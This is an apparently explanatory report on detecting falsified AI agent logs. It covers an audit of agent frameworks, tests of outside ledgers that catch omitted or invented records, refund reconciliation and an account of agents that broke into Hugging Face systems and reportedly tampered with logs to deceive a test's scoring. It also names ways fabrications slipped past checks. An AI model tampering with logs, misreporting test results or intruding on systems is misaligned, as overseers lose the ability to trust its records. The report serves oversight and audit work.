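Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks by having a language model score their source code at fixed versions and cite a file and line for each score. None of the frameworks kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three partially met this standard with an append-only audit log, but the harness wrote the log itself. A model from another company repeated the scoring and also found no framework that fully met the standard. People re-judged 33 of the audit's other scores but none of these, so this finding rests on the models' scoring. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, which excludes Anthropic's Claude Code.

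If only the harness writes the log, a careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues altered copies of 115 records of coding runs, removing a message from 46, rewriting one in 28 and inserting an invented one in 41. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged altered and unaltered copies one at a time.

| Reader | All altered copies flagged | Copies with a removed message flagged | Unaltered copies flagged |
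|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 39% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.2% | 83% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 22% | 20.0% |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 35% | 9.6% |

Gemini found the most alterations but also flagged two in five unaltered records. DeepSeek's model flagged records with a removed message about as often as unaltered ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for detecting omissions.

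These alterations were made after the runs, but the researchers also used the 28 records that aider had falsified during its runs, all with valid hash chains. They asked two of the models whether these records were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as doubtful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek's model flagged 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude identified the invented sentence in all 14 records that had one. The sentence stated that the tests had passed, but the record contained no test output. A missing reply may not leave a conflict like this in the record.

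The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the code, naming the fault from the harness's record in 74% to 91% of the main set of runs. They also overrated their evidence. The share of citations they called corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that met the researchers' mechanical rule. An auditor who uses a model to review logs could therefore get a correct diagnosis along with unjustified confidence in the record.

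### A second record at two boundaries

Dai and colleagues then built a ledger outside the harness. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request the harness sends and every reply it gets. Another process logs every program that starts and every file that changes on the machine. The ledger is append-only and hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format and a short list of exemptions.

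Checking each ledger entry against the harness's record finds omissions, such as a model reply that the harness never saved. Checking each entry in the harness's record against the ledger finds inventions and rewrites, such as a sentence that the model never produced. Together, the two checks found all 28 falsehoods in the 28 runs that the researchers had falsified while the runs were in progress.

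Three harder tests used one record at a time, as an auditor would:

| Records | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after the researchers extended the exemptions |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

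The searches found 43 of 44 omissions in the first row and 29 of 30 in the second, far more than any reader with a tolerable false-alarm rate.

Most of the 37 false alarms had one harmless cause. A harness often saves the last tool output of a run without sending it to the model, so the ledger's record of model traffic doesn't contain it. The researchers had exempted this for one harness in advance and extended the exemption to two more after reading the results. The figure of one false alarm is optimistic because they fitted part of the exemption list to those same records. The test with rules fixed beforehand is better evidence. It produced no false alarms, and its rules were strict enough to flag all 199 unaltered records from the two main tests when the researchers compared each with the ledger of a different task.

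The third row needs a correction. The researchers' preregistered scoring script couldn't read opencode's database export properly and found 3 of 8 omissions. The researchers counted all 8 after decoding the export. Using the script's original count, the total would be 47 of 56.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the rules would miss. The rules caught all 65 attempts that used new text. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 passed because the search checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times. A one-line fix caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but a repaired search also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records.

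In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test's output to a pass before sending it to the model and writing it to its own record, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic also contained the false result. The machine's record still had the test program's exit code, which showed the failure in all 11 runs where the output was changed. The check raised no alarm in 14 runs with unaltered output. For the shop, a copy of what the model read therefore can't prove that the payment service paid a refund.

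If a harness changes a run's last tool output, the change can go undetected because the ledger holds only the exit code to compare it with. The searches also don't check the prompts the harness writes. The method assumes that the harness can't bypass the proxy and that the company running the system doesn't rewrite the ledger. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced the first assumption by blocking every other network connection.

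The tests used the same short coding tasks as the rest of the study, and a script made most of the alterations. None of the harnesses issued refunds or sent emails, so the detection rates may not apply to the shop. The overhead was low. The ledger needed to store about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, although the researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

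### Reconciling refunds with the payment ledger

The shop doesn't need a complete outside ledger to start. It can export one night's refunds from the agent log and the payment service, then match them by the request number that the harness saves before each call:

| Request | Agent log | Payment ledger | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-0201 | €40, success | €40, paid | Match |
| R-0202 | €65, timeout | €65, paid | Outcome now known |
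| R-0203 | €25, success | Nothing | Missing from ledger |
| R-0204 | €30, success | €300, paid | Different amount |
| R-0205 | Nothing | €18, paid | Missing from log |
| R-0206 | €240, denied | Nothing | Expected difference |
| R-0207 | Intent record only | €52, refused | Outcome now known |
| No number | Nothing | €55, paid on order 7809 | Unidentified |

The exports should include a few minutes before and after the night, because the two clocks may differ and a payment can go through after the harness has stopped waiting. If an entry has no request number, the auditor can look for the same order, amount and approximate time in the other record, but should mark any match as probable.

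R-0203 is urgent because a customer may be waiting for money that is logged as received. The refund tool may have caught an error without reporting it and returned normally, or a fallback may have sent the refund through another payment service. The auditor needs to check that service's ledger before concluding that the log entry is false.

The request number for R-0205 follows the harness's own sequence, so the harness probably sent the refund and lost the record. The model provider's copy can show whether the model requested the refund. The mismatch in R-0204 could come from an error in how the log formats amounts, or from a change to the request after the harness logged it. The auditor should compare R-0204 with the amount the model asked for.

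The €55 refund is harder to explain. Zhao describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record shows who sent the fourth email. The shop can avoid this ambiguity by giving the agent its own credentials for the payment service and forbidding staff to use them.

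R-0206 appears in the log but not in the ledger because a blocked refund never leaves the harness. The shop can exempt such cases, but it should write the exemption before the first comparison and count how many mismatches it hides. In the GPT-5.5 tests, one of Dai and colleagues' exemptions hid a real change from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The shop's exemption should apply only when the ledger has no matching payment, because a payment for R-0206 would mean the block had failed.

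Excluding the €55 refund, which staff traced to a colleague, the ledger contains five requests from the agent. The log has entries for four of them, so coverage is 80%, or 60% if an intent record alone doesn't count. The log also lists three refunds as successful. Two of these appear in the ledger, and the amounts match for only one. Checking only whether requests in the ledger also appear in the log would have missed R-0203.

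Afterwards, the shop should add each finding to the audit trail as a new record and leave the original entries unchanged. Zhao recommends naming an independent writer for every class of consequential action and running the comparison routinely. That writer should keep only the fields the decision rule needs, because each additional record also holds customers' data.

### What each outside record leaves out

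Refunds are easy to reconcile because another company keeps accounts of them. Other actions require different records, and each has its own gaps.

| Record | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the harness and its tools | Requests and replies that pass through it, including failures | Calls that take another route; refusals inside the harness; anything the tool does after replying |
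| Model provider's copy | Prompts and replies, including tool calls that the harness rejected | Whether the harness carried out a call; a final tool output that never went back to the model; calls to another provider |
| Tool's own log | What took effect, even after the harness stopped waiting | Requests that never arrived; the approval behind an action; who used a shared account |
| Operating system's record | Programs started, files changed and exit codes | The content of a program's output; actions on another company's systems |

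A gateway is independent only if the agent's team can't change the gateway's records. If the same administrator controls the harness and the gateway, comparing their records can reveal accidental gaps, but it is weaker evidence that nothing was deliberately omitted.

A company can also check its own ledger against the provider's copies of model calls. For the three harnesses in the main GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and each was identical to the proxy's copy. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The company should find out which calls its provider stores, and for how long, before it needs the copies.

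The comparison also needs a list of call identifiers from outside the harness. If the auditor takes the identifiers from the agent log, they won't know to request the provider's copy of any call missing from that log. If the provider hosts the whole agent, not just the model, it may write both records, so the shop would need another source.

Halts require a different comparison, because a payment service or mail server would not normally record that the agent stopped. The provider's copy can still show that a run was cut short, if the model's last reply requests a tool and nothing follows. The auditor can list every such run and check that the agent log records why it stopped. The control panel's record of stop orders and the supervisor's record of ended processes can help identify the cause.

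### Estimating what both records missed

Reconciliation finds events that are missing from one record but present in the other. It can't find events missing from both, but an auditor can estimate how many there are from the overlap between the records. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

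Suppose that during a month the harness's log contains 90 error events from calls to outside services, and the gateway's log contains 80. Reconciliation matches 72 of them. The harness therefore recorded 72 of the gateway's 80 events, or 90%. If it recorded the same share of all errors, its 90 entries represent about 100 errors:

```
estimated total         = 90 × 80 / 72 = 100
in at least one record  = 90 + 80 − 72 = 98
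missed by both          = 100 − 98     = 2
```

A common approximation gives a standard error of about 1.6 events, so anything from 0 to about 5 missed events would be unsurprising. That range accounts only for chance, and the estimate also assumes that the two records miss events independently, which isn't true when the same failure affects both.

Suppose the harness and the gateway run on the same machine, and a crash erases another 20 errors from both logs. The counts are still 90, 80 and 72, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is now 120, and 22 errors are missing from both logs instead of 2. The formula measures each log's coverage using only the events in the other, so it can't account for errors that a crash removes from both. Collecting more months of data with the same fault won't correct the underestimate.

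Errors that are hard for both systems to record have a similar effect. Suppose there are 60 rejected requests and 40 dropped connections. Both records contain all the rejected requests, but the harness records only 20 of the dropped connections and the gateway only 10, with 5 in common. The totals are 80 and 70 with an overlap of 65, which gives an estimate of only 86 errors. Estimating the two types separately gives 60 and 40, which add up to the correct total of 100. The shop should therefore make a separate estimate for each cell of its matrix where the counts are large enough.

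Some faults make the estimate too high. If four of the 72 matching pairs lack a request number and the auditor fails to match them, the estimated total rises to about 106. A backup logger that writes only when the main one fails also inflates the estimate, because the two logs overlap less than independent logs would.

The method doesn't work for rare halts. If each record contains one spending-cap halt, but not the same one, the overlap is zero and the formula divides by zero. The shop has to rely on drills for those cells.

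The shop can make shared failures less likely by running the gateway on a different machine with separate storage. It should report any period when both systems were down separately from the estimate. The payment ledger should keep recording refunds during a crash at the shop, so the auditor can check those hours directly. Even a good estimate can't make Zhao's verdict "supported", because one of the two missing events could be the violation.

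### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation had to combine records from more than one system. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of how it recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face started with the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, then correlated the actions with logs from its own platform. The count covers only the actions the company could recover, and it could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted content.

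According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face first disclosed the incident on 16 July, three days after the last recovered action, and published a technical reconstruction on 27 July. The first notice reported access to some internal datasets and credentials while the company was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. The reconstruction added a detailed timeline and counts of actions. Dubach warns that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the environment.

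OpenAI's technical report on the incident covers earlier signs at the company: agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and an outage that agents caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI published that report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the last action that Hugging Face had recovered. An outside analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared the same day. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research worked on it at OpenAI's offices over six days. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, says that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to deceive the test's scoring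 system.

The outside investigation was limited in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, but the edition on Redwood Research's website (2026) gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, one that also examined whether particular training runs had caused the behavior, could take weeks or months.
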